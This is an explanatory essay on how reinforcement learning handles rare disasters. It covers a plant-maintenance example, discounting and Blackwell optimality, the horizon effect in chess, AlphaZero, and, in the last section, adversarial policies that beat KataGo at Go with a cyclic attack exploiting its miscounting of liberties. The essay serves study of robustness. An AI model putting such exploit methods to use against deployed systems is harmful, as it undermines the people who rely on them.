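# Reinforcement learning and rare disasters: can a learned policy look beyond the next step?

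## Short-sighted decisions, long-run value and rare disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. Its applications include board games, healthcare, finance and training language models.

A system can pick the action that looks best at every step and still end in disaster, as a chess player can win pieces and lose the game. Training the system to maximize its total reward over the long run should fix this, because avoiding a large loss next year can then outweigh a small loss today. Whether this works is much less clear when the large loss is so rare that the system may never encounter it in training, or when the world has changed since training ended.

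### Agents, rewards and values

The standard vocabulary comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's main textbook. The agent learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

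A small example shows most of what can go wrong. The owner of a plant decides each morning whether to run it hard, which earns 10 that day, or to run it with maintenance, which earns 9. Each day of hard running has a 1/1,000 chance of causing a failure that costs 5,000. The bill arrives the next morning, and the repair leaves the plant as good as before. Maintenance prevents these failures. The expected cost of running hard is therefore 5 a day, which leaves an average of 5 a day, compared with 9 for maintenance. The failure counts as a rare catastrophe here because its probability is very low but its cost is large enough to change which policy is best.

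To compare policies, an agent needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and the value of a state is this expected total, starting from that state and following a given policy. A steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), so at a discount factor of 0.99 permanent maintenance is worth 9 × 100 = 900.

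Values at neighbouring steps have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how. In words, the value of a state under the best policy is the expected reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities. In symbols:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. For the plant, the equation can be solved by hand. If v is the value of a morning with no bill to pay, maintenance is worth 9 + γv and running hard is worth 10 + γ(v − 5). The 5 is the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner starts the next day 5,000 poorer. Both values include γv, so maintenance is better when 9 is greater than 10 − 5γ, which is true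 whenever γ is above 0.2.

Someone who already knows the probabilities and rewards can compute exact answers with Richard Bellman's equation and the methods that Ronald Howard and David Blackwell built around it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies learning without that knowledge as the central problem of reinforcement learning.

One of the main solutions is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) formalized in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects each forecast against the weather. A temporal-difference method compares each forecast with the next one. If Monday's forecast was 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, it immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. Applied to values,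 the rule after each step is V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. The step size α sets how much of the gap to close. The agent needs no table of probabilities, because frequent outcomes change the estimate more often than rare ones. A version of the rule keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, so the agent can choose between actions.

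The plant's owner should choose maintenance. A learned policy might still run the plant hard, for five different reasons. Reinforcement learning by itself addresses only the first, which is an objective that ignores everything after today.

### An objective that counts only today

Setting γ to 0 in the Bellman equation removes everything after the immediate reward, so the agent chooses the action with the largest r(s, a). This is per-step optimisation. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" in their textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It compares only the immediate rewards, 10 and 9, and so runs the plant hard every day.

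The same chapter points out that myopia does no harm when actions affect only the immediate reward. If the plant's accountant charged the expected loss of 5 to the day that caused it, the comparison would be 5 against 9, and a myopic rule would choose correctly. A per-step system can therefore work if today's reward includes future harm, but somebody must already know how much harm to expect. A value function is an attempt to learn that figure from experience. For the plant, any discount factor above 0.2 is enough to reach the right decision, given correct probabilities.

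### Too few samples

A learner does not start with the correct probabilities. If it runs the plant hard for 100 days, the probability of seeing no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. In about nine trials out of ten, the record therefore shows 10 a day, and a method that learns only from that record will rank hard running above maintenance, however far-sighted its objective. Most of the other trials contain one failure and average −40 a day, and no 100-day trial can produce the true average of 5. A 95% chance of observing at least one failure requires 2,995 days of hard running, more than eight years.

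Sutton and Barto show that average returns converge to the true values as the number of visits to each state approaches infinity. After only 100 visits, a rare disaster may not have occurred, so the average can still be far from the true value.

A single failure does not reliably correct the learner's estimate either. Suppose an agent updates its estimate of the daily net result of running hard with a constant step size of 0.01. The failure lowers the estimate from 10 to −40. If the agent then gives up running hard, the estimate stays at −40, and the agent makes the right choice from a badly wrong estimate. If it keeps experimenting, each uneventful trial moves the estimate 1% of the remaining distance back towards 10. After 390 such trials the estimate is above 9 again, and running hard looks better than maintenance. The probability of 390 trials without another failure is about two in three.

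The obvious remedy is to let the agent learn from more failures in a simulator, a computer model of the environment where it can fail without real harm. But a faithful simulator would still produce only one failure per thousand days, so some researchers use importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they actually occur and reweights the results to remove the bias.

### A discount factor that hides delay

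Suppose hard running does its damage slowly. The daily probability is still 1/1,000 and the loss is still 5,000, but the loss comes 500 days later. The long-run averages are unchanged, at 5 a day for hard running and 9 for maintenance. But a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies a loss 500 days away by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. This reduces the expected daily loss from 5 to 0.03, so hard running is worth 9.97 a day and looks better than maintenance at 9. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected daily loss is 3.0, so hard running is worth only 7 and maintenance looks better. The preferred choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9968.

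*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes a discount factor γ as equivalent to a fixed probability, 1 − γ, that at each step the agent drops out for good and earns nothing more. At 0.99, the owner acts as if the plant had a 1% chance each day of closing forever, and so less than a 1% chance of still being open when the bill comes. Ignoring the bill would be sensible if the plant really faced that risk, but the discount factor usually has no such justification. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications it is just a parameter that helps the algorithm converge or reduces the variance of its estimates. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, says that researchers typically don't explain their choice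 and most often use a value around 0.9. At 0.9, the plant's owner would ignore any bill more than 15 days away.

Discounting can also make an agent accept more risk to reach its goal sooner. For example, a safe route to a goal might take 100 steps, while a short cut takes 10 but has a 5% chance of ending in a ditch. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.37 and the short cut 0.86. The safe route is worth more only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. A similar trade-off arises in language models that learn to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten a model's answers, and warns that smaller discount factors can favour policies that sacrifice some probability of success.

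Using a higher discount factor γ raises the question of how high it should be, which Blackwell partly answered in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1, and Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's account of the proof, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times unless they are equal throughout. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing below 1, and the ranking never changes beyond it. For the plant with the delayed bill, the last crossing is at 0.9968, and maintenance is the Blackwell-optimal policy.

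How high the discount factor must be depends on the problem, and no single value is high enough for all of them. Denis shows this with an agent that can either stay put, for a tiny reward of ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 per step forever. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε is greater than γᴴ, so for any γ below 1, a long enough walk makes staying look better. Denis labels the paper a work in progress, but this result is easy to check by hand. The same happens in the plant example, where a factor of 0.999 handled a delay of 500 days but fails once the delay reaches 1,609. An engineer who knows the distance, the small reward and the large reward can choose a suitable factor, but Denis proves that knowing only two of the three is not enough.

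Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a formula that gives a safe discount factor for any finite problem, based on its number of states, the size of its rewards and the precision of its probabilities. The formula is a theoretical advance because it needs no further assumptions about the problem, but it is extremely cautious. For the plant with the next-day bill, where any discount factor above 0.2 is enough, it gives one that begins with 63 nines after the decimal point.

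Raising the discount factor step by step until the policy looks sensible is not reliable either. In one of their examples, the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a sequence that gives rewards of 0 now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after, for a total of −2. A myopic agent correctly takes the 1. An agent with a discount factor between 0.25 and 0.5 takes the sequence, because it gives enough weight to the gain of 6 but too little to the loss that follows. Above 0.5, the agent correctly takes the 1 again. They also prove that even with only two policies, which one is better can switch any number of times as the discount factor rises.

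Setting γ very close to 1 also has drawbacks, and a major one is that learning needs more data. In an error bound that Denis adapts from earlier work, the part due to limited samples grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 100, and since the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, offsetting that takes roughly 10,000 times as many samples. This is a worst-case bound, and Denis notes that such bounds are often too loose to be informative, but raising γ to make a policy less short-sighted does make a shortage of samples worse. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also describes a numerical problem. When γ is almost 1, finite-precision arithmetic can make it hard to distinguish policies that the Blackwell criterion would separate, so the paper recommends a factor above the threshold but not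 too close to 1.

Even the right discount factor does not guarantee the right policy. Denis ran a learning algorithm with proven error guarantees on a version of the staying-or-walking problem, using a discount factor less than one ten-billionth above the threshold. In all five runs, after about 26 billion samples each, the algorithm learned the policy that takes the small reward. With the factor at 0.85, about 0.003 above the threshold, and a looser error tolerance, all five runs found the right policy, though they needed about 100 billion samples. Near the threshold, the two policies have almost the same discounted value, even though their long-run rewards may differ enormously, so the algorithm can return the wrong policy and still be within the permitted error.

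A learner also cannot always know when to stop learning. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, constructed an algorithm that learns Blackwell-optimal policies from noisy data, with a probability of error that falls towards zero. They also proved that a learner can stop after finite time with a guarantee only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman conditions for both the long-run average and the gains made along the way. The plant violates this condition if the failure rate is exactly 1 in 5,000 and the bill comes the next day. Both policies then earn 9 a day in the long run, and hard running is slightly better because its profit comes before its bills. At any higher rate, maintenance is better, and no finite record of failures can rule out a slightly higher rate. The harm is small here because both policies earn almost the same near such a tie.

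### An average that accepts some disasters

Suppose instead that a failure costs 500, charged the next day. The expected cost is 0.5 a day, so hard running earns 9.5 a day on average, more than maintenance does. Over a year, maintenance earns 3,285 for certain. Hard running earns about 3,468 on average: 3,650 in the 69% of years without a failure, 3,150 in the 25% with one, and 2,650 or less in the remaining 5%.

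An agent that runs the plant hard here has judged probability and delay correctly. The Bellman equation weights each outcome by its probability, so the risk of a disaster is worth taking if the disaster is rare enough. Whether the owner should accept that risk depends on their attitude to risk, which more data or a higher discount factor cannot determine.

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be well understood as maximising expected cumulative reward. On this view, an owner who especially dislikes failures should give them a larger penalty. Counting each failure as 1,100 instead of 500 makes maintenance the better policy. But this adds the same penalty to every failure, and people's tolerance for a loss often depends on what they have already lost. An owner with 600 in the bank could pay for one failure in a year but not two. The alternative is to change what the agent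 maximises, for instance by using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss across a set fraction of outcomes with the largest losses.

Some choices look risk-averse only because the cost of failure has been miscounted. If a failure closes the plant for good, it costs the owner the 500 plus all the profit the plant would have earned afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, maintenance is worth 900, while hard running is worth about 950 if the owner can repair the plant and 865 if not. An owner who can't repair the plant and only wants the best average should therefore choose maintenance. The ordinary Bellman equation gives this answer without any added risk aversion, as long as the model includes the permanent closure.

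### A world that changes

Finally, suppose that a failure costs 5,000 again but the failure rate during training was 1 in 10,000. Hard running then cost 0.5 a day in failures and netted 9.5, so a learner with plenty of data, a suitable discount factor and the goal of maximizing average return would have been right to choose it. Then the machines age, or a supplier changes a part, and the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. The unchanged policy now nets 5 a day, while the alternative would net 9.

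*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists non-stationarity (a changing environment) among the things that can break the assumptions of a Markov decision process. The equations use one fixed set of probabilities, and a policy that is optimal for one set can be poor for another. For the plant, the break-even failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, so the rate only has to double before running it hard loses its advantage.

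The change is also hard to notice. After the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the next 100 days still pass without a failure with probability 0.905. The first failure takes 1,000 days on average, and over that time the owner's expected regret (the reward lost compared with the best available policy) reaches 4,000. Even then, one failure is weak evidence of a change, because the old rate would produce at least one failure in 1,000 days about 10% of the time.

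Continued learning helps somewhat. In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto say a method with a constant step size suits changing environments, because new results keep changing the estimate. But the same constant step size erased the effect of a failure on the estimate after 390 days without another. Forgetting quickly lets a learner follow changes in common events, but it also makes the learner lose track of rare ones.

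An agent can also plan for a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that values can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and they extend their results to robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises its value under the worst probabilities in a specified set. If the set runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the robust policy is to maintain the plant from the beginning. This costs the owner 0.5 a day for as long as the failure rate stays low, and it doesn't protect against changes outside the set.

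## Chess: winning pieces and losing the game

The Légal trap, named after an eighteenth-century French chess player, shows how optimising each step separately can lose a game. The usual version begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6, where a letter and a number name a square, K, B and N stand for king, bishop and knight, "x" marks a capture and "+" a check. Black's bishop now attacks a white knight, and the white queen is behind it on the same diagonal. White moves the knight anyway, taking a pawn (5.Nxe5). Black takes the queen (5...Bxd1), and two moves later a white bishop and two knights give checkmate (6.Bxf7+ Ke7 7.Nd5).

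Players value the pieces in pawns, usually 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and call the total "material". By that count Black is 7 ahead in the final position. The table shows what a program that counts material would calculate for taking the queen, depending on how many half-moves (single moves by one player) it searches.

| Half-moves searched | Best line for both sides, as far as the search goes | Black's gain |
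|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black takes the queen | 9 |
| 2 | Black takes the queen, White takes the bishop | 6 |
| 3 | Black takes the queen, White takes a pawn with check, Black's king moves | 8 |
| 4 | The same three half-moves, then White's knight gives checkmate | Game lost |

To a program that searches up to three half-moves ahead, taking the queen looks like the best move. The fourth half-move is checkmate, but a program that searches that far still has to check whether Black has a legal move left, because White's last move captures nothing and the material count stays at 8. Black should have taken the knight with a pawn. White would then have taken the bishop on g4 and been one pawn ahead, but Black would have avoided the mate.

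The only reward in chess is the result of the game. People count material as a substitute because the result is usually too far away to calculate. Here it is close enough to calculate. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 810,000 possible sequences of four half-moves, which a fast program can check in a fraction of a second. For thirty half-moves there would be about 2 × 10⁴⁴, which is too many to check.

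### The horizon effect

A chess program can't search every line to the end, so it has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to the errors caused by the interaction between the scoring rule and the rule for when to stop. For example, the search misses a loss that comes just after the stopping point, so the score doesn't include it.

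The program may also actively delay a loss until it falls beyond the search depth. Suppose it searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it can sacrifice a rook to delay losing the queen until the eighth, it counts a loss of 5 points instead of 9 and chooses the sacrifice, though it will then lose both pieces, worth 14 points. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which black pawns are about to capture a white bishop. Any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost, but early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead, and a couple of forcing moves can delay a capture beyond that range.

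This is a harsher form of short-sightedness than the low discount factor that hid the plant's delayed repair bill. Discounting shrinks a distant loss gradually, whereas a fixed search depth removes any loss beyond it completely, so it can seem worth giving something up to delay a loss past that point. A plant owner who looked only at this year's accounts would likewise have reason to pay a fee to move a bill into January.

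The standard remedy is quiescence search, which searches past the normal depth until the position settles and only then scores it. In Légal's trap, a version that follows only captures would still miss the mate, because the final knight move is not a capture. A version that also follows checks would find it. Neither version helps much against a slow loss that involves no captures or checks for many moves.

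### Learning value from the result alone

The other way to deal with the horizon is to improve the score. A value function is meant to score a position by everything that tends to follow from it, so that stopping the search early does less harm.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned such a function from the rules and its own games. The paper compared it with Stockfish, a conventional program that scored positions using features and weights that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero used a neural network that outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

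AlphaZero starts with random settings and plays both sides of every game. When a game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards π, which records how often AlphaZero's search tried each move. The third keeps the parameters θ small, to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

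Each training position's target is the final result of its game, whether the position comes from move 10 or move 60. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average result, so if AlphaZero wins seven of ten games from similar positions and loses three, the best v is 0.4. Winning a queen changes the target only if it changes the result. Training on final results is the wait-until-Saturday method from Sutton's weather example. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) mentions that AlphaZero trained without discounting, so a checkmate 60 moves away counts as much as one on the next move.

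A side effect is that AlphaZero does not favor faster wins. Tomašev and colleagues also trained it on a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces, and it occasionally took its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. This looks absurd to a human player, but the objective does not penalize it.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller account of AlphaZero in 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They report that it trained for about nine hours on chess, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. In several games it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage, the reverse of what Black did in Légal's trap.

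### Material first, exceptions later

AlphaZero was never given values for the chess pieces, but they can be estimated from its games. Tomašev and colleagues took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself and fitted a simple formula that predicts the result from the difference in the number of each type of piece. With a pawn set at 1, the fitted values were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to the traditional 3, 3, 5 and 9. These values describe which pieces tend to win games rather than how AlphaZero decides, because its network contains no such list and takes the whole position into account.

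McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the order in which this knowledge appears. They saved copies of the network during a million-step training run and tested how well familiar chess concepts predicted each copy's value output. The network learned the importance of material first, largely between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and refined it afterwards. Mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter in the same period, and king safety became a clear influence from about step 32,000. The method measures correlation, so it can't prove that the network reasons with these concepts.

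It makes sense for material to come first, because the side with more of it usually wins. But the exceptions are dangerous because the rule is so reliable. Suppose that taking an undefended queen wins 999 games out of 1,000 and loses the other one. If a win is scored as 1 and a loss as −1, a network that ignores the exception predicts 0.998 every time, and its average squared error is only 0.004. Learning to recognise the trap can reduce the error by no more than that, while misjudging evenly balanced positions could add hundreds of times as much. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct the mistake early, and until then the program takes every undefended queen it can. A rule that was right only 60% of the time would do less damage, since the program would put less weight on it.

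Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, noticed something like this when McGrath and colleagues showed him games between copies of the network from different stages of training. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The copy from step 32,000 understood material well, but it seemed to underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the copy from step 64,000. By step 128,000, the network was better at distinguishing which sacrifices to accept, and it could sometimes take the material, defend against the attack and win.

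This is one expert's judgment from samples of 100 games, though he gave it before seeing the measurements. The researchers then had the copies play from openings that Kramnik selected. In 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings, the 64,000-step copy beat the 32,000-step copy in 82.3% and lost 4.1%. But it also won 76.6% from quiet openings, so evaluating sacrifices better can explain only part of its advantage.

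### When an average hides the one bad reply

AlphaZero doesn't choose its moves from v alone. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by repeated sampling. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the rule for picking moves along the way, which is to take the move a with the largest

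Q(s, a) + C(s) P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all moves from the position. C sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. For the opponent's moves, the search looks for what is best for the opponent. When it reaches a new position, the network supplies v, and the search averages v into the Q of every move on the path. After a set number of simulations (800 in training), AlphaZero chooses a move according to how often it tried each one. Later in the game, it plays the one it tried most.

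The older method, minimax, assumes that each side makes its best move and passes back the score of that single line. In the preface to his textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) explains that minimax programs traditionally tried every move because a deep attack may lie behind one that seems harmless. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves some moves out and passes back average scores.

Averages can be badly misleading here. Suppose a move leaves your opponent 30 replies, and you win after 29 of them and lose after one. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is (29 − 1)/30, or about 0.93, so the move looks almost certain to win. But a good opponent will choose the one reply that beats you, so the move's true value is −1.

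The search eventually corrects itself, because it tries the opponent's better replies more often. If it has tried each reply once and then uses every further simulation on the losing one, the average falls to 0 after another 28. But a refutation can be several moves deep. If 1,000 simulations have already counted as wins before the search finds it, the average only falls to 0 after another 1,000 losses. A minimax search would change its evaluation as soon as it found the refutation.

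If the 30 replies were equally likely accidents rather than an opponent's choices, 0.93 would be the right value for anyone who cares about the average result. The plant's failures are accidents of this kind. Whether averaging is a mistake therefore depends on whether chance or an opponent produces the bad outcome. It also depends on how the owner feels about risk, as with the plant's smaller repair bill.

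### Traps in real games

Before AlphaZero, this weakness was one explanation for why sampling searches did well at Go and badly at chess. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012, first presented in 2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman defined a "soft trap" as a position in which a wrong move gives the opponent a guaranteed way to gain a significant advantage within a few moves. They searched 50 complete grandmaster games for positions where minimax searches of two and eight half-moves gave significantly different values for the best move. They found at least one such position in 52% of the games.

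In one example, a trap lies beyond the horizon of a short search. Black is in check, and a search of two half-moves selects a king move into the corner. White can then advance a pawn and trap Black's rook. Black can delay the loss for two moves by giving check with a bishop, but still has to give up queen and rook for White's queen. A search of eight half-moves finds the right move, a pawn move that removes the threat.

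They also tested how well a sampling search played chess. Such a search usually estimates who is winning by finishing the game with random moves. To give it a fair chance, they replaced these random playouts with the scoring rule of GNU Chess, an established program. Even with 50,000 simulations, it played only about as well as an exhaustive search that looked two half-moves ahead and used the same scoring rule. They concluded that good scoring was not enough and that the structure of chess was part of the problem.

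That result no longer holds. AlphaZero used the same kind of averaging and beat one of the best minimax programs in the world, while examining about 60,000 positions a second against its opponent's 60 million. The difference was the network that guided its search. The network's move probabilities direct simulations towards the dangerous reply from the start. If 90% of simulations go to the one refutation among the 30 replies, the average is −0.8 instead of 0.93, which is close to the minimax answer. The network can also recognise some threats without searching. McGrath and colleagues could tell from its internal activity whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate. Training also pulls the probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, so a refutation that took hundreds of simulations to find in one game can be among the first moves tried in the next.

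The search then depends on the network's initial estimates, which can be wrong about unusual moves. Maharaj and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a famous composed puzzle in which White can force mate in 15 moves but must sacrifice a knight while already behind in material. They gave a corrected version to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. After searching 60 million positions, it had not found the mate. Its network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and rated another move higher, and that other move took up 92.5% of the search. Stockfish 14, which still used minimax, found the mate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

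A single puzzle designed to be hard is weak evidence about normal play. When the researchers supplied the first move, Leela found the rest after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. Like Leela, Stockfish had been slow at first because it spends less effort on moves that look bad. Any program that saves time this way can miss a rare move that matters.

More simulations do not always help either. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, designed games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. In a range of these games, longer searches led to worse decisions. Far enough down the tree, the share of winning positions is almost the same after a good move as after a bad one, so averaging over many deep positions blurs the difference. They also proved that longer searches can lead to worse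 decisions even when the program scores every position perfectly. The proof covers only games where wrong moves turn wins into losses at the highest possible rate. For 1,000 simulations, it also requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, compared with the 0.4 that Ramanujan and colleagues had used for chess.

To measure how easily one bad move can lose a chess game, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions and used deep Stockfish searches to judge every move. In about 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the predicted winner. This probably exaggerates the danger, because their measure ignores draws and counts a slip from slightly better to slightly worse as a change of winner. They did not show that real chess programs get worse with more search, and AlphaZero's results against Stockfish improved with more thinking time.

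### What chess makes easy

AlphaZero shows that a policy trained only on the final result of each game can learn to give up a queen's worth of material for a distant win. But chess is unusually well suited to learning this, and the plant lacks most of the conditions that make it so.

The rules of ordinary chess never change, but Tomašev and colleagues studied nine variants and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each. In one, pawns can also move sideways, and the fitted value of a knight drops from 3.05 pawns to 1.8. Giving up a knight for two pawns is therefore a bad trade in ordinary chess but a slightly good one in that variant. A policy trained on the ordinary rules would keep avoiding that trade, just as the plant's owner would keep running the machines hard after the failure rate had risen.

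The simulator is also perfect, because the rules of chess are a complete model of the game. Every position AlphaZero reaches in its search could occur in a real game. A simulator of the plant would depend on an estimated failure rate, and researchers who have since adapted AlphaZero's methods to electricity grids must also rely on approximate models.

AlphaZero loses often in training. It starts by playing random games, and one side loses every game that isn't a draw. Defeats are so common that in 80% of training games, as McGrath and colleagues describe, the program resigns once its expected score falls to 5% or less. Its opponent is a copy of itself that improves at the same rate and exploits its mistakes, so when one side learns to set a trap, the other soon learns to avoid it. The plant, by contrast, fails one day in a thousand however well the owner understands the risk. Even in board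 games, self-play exposes only the weaknesses that the program happens to find, and people later beat superhuman Go programs by looking for others.

After AlphaZero loses a game, the pieces go back to their starting squares, and only a training example carries over. When a plant closes for good, there is no later operation that the experience could improve.

Chess also limits how bad an outcome can be. The worst result is a loss, which is worth −1 however many blunders led to it. For a program that otherwise always wins, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a game lowers the expected result from 1 to 0.998, which will rarely change the best move. The same daily probability of failure cuts the plant's average profit from 10 to 5.

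## Go: superhuman programs that still lose to unfamiliar play

Go programs that learn by self-play are far stronger than any human, yet a weak player can beat them by steering the game into positions that rarely came up in training. The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns much as AlphaZero does, with a neural network guiding a tree search.

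Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. KataGo was using 4,096 visits (tree-search simulations) per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players.

### How KataGo loses a large group

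In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

Researchers call the attacker's method a cyclic attack. Suppose KataGo plays Black. White places a small group where Black is likely to surround it, and Black's surrounding stones join into a ring. White then builds a wall around the outside of the ring. Black could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which would open new liberties, but KataGo plays elsewhere because it rates the ring as safe. White fills the ring's liberties one by one and captures the whole ring.

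For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the estimate can remain high many moves after the program's position can no longer be saved.

Extra search helps much less here than in the Légal trap, where one more half-move was enough to find the checkmate. At 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour even on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

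People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Why self-play leaves the flaw in place

Wu suggested an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanged information only with its neighbours. Such a network can count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. The totals are correct if the group is shaped like a line or a tree, because every branch has an end. In a ring, the count can go all the way round and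 add the same liberties again, so the network might count six liberties as twelve.

Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited the position to break the ring but left the other relevant features alone. He was more than 70% confident that the main cause was the type of network combined with a shortage of examples.

Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. As with the undefended queens in chess, training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct the mistake. The correct way of counting is also harder to learn.

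Self-play makes this blind spot harder to correct because the opponent shares it. A program that rates a ring as safe gives a low value to moves that would wall it in, so neither copy tends to try them. If a doomed ring does appear, its owner may still win, and the program is then trained to rate the position as good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked for this kind of error by comparing self-play results with the correct value of each position. It found evidence of players winning from theoretically lost positions, although the paper's improved training method did not always make these cases less common.

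### The same rules with different probabilities

When KataGo makes a move, the next position it faces depends on the opponent's reply, so the opponent is part of its environment. When the attacker replaces a copy of KataGo as the opponent, the rules and the reward stay the same, but the probability of each next position changes. Dangerous rings go from appearing in fewer than one game in a thousand to appearing in nearly every game. KataGo's environment has changed, just as the plant's did when its failure rate rose.

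It also separates two kinds of skill. If u(π, o) is the expected result of policy π against opponent o, and D is the usual mix of opponents, then

average-case skill = E[u(π, o)] for o drawn from D

worst-case skill = minₒ u(π, o)

Self-play mostly improves a program's average performance. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games with a dangerous ring. If one game in a thousand has such a ring, the program wins 98.9% overall, and telling it apart from a program without the flaw would take tens of thousands of games. But it wins only 3% of its games against an opponent who builds a ring every time.

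This is how the attacker can beat KataGo while losing to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. With no further training, the same attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the flaw isn't peculiar to KataGo. Those win rates are low, but a player this weak should have won almost no games.

### Training on known attacks

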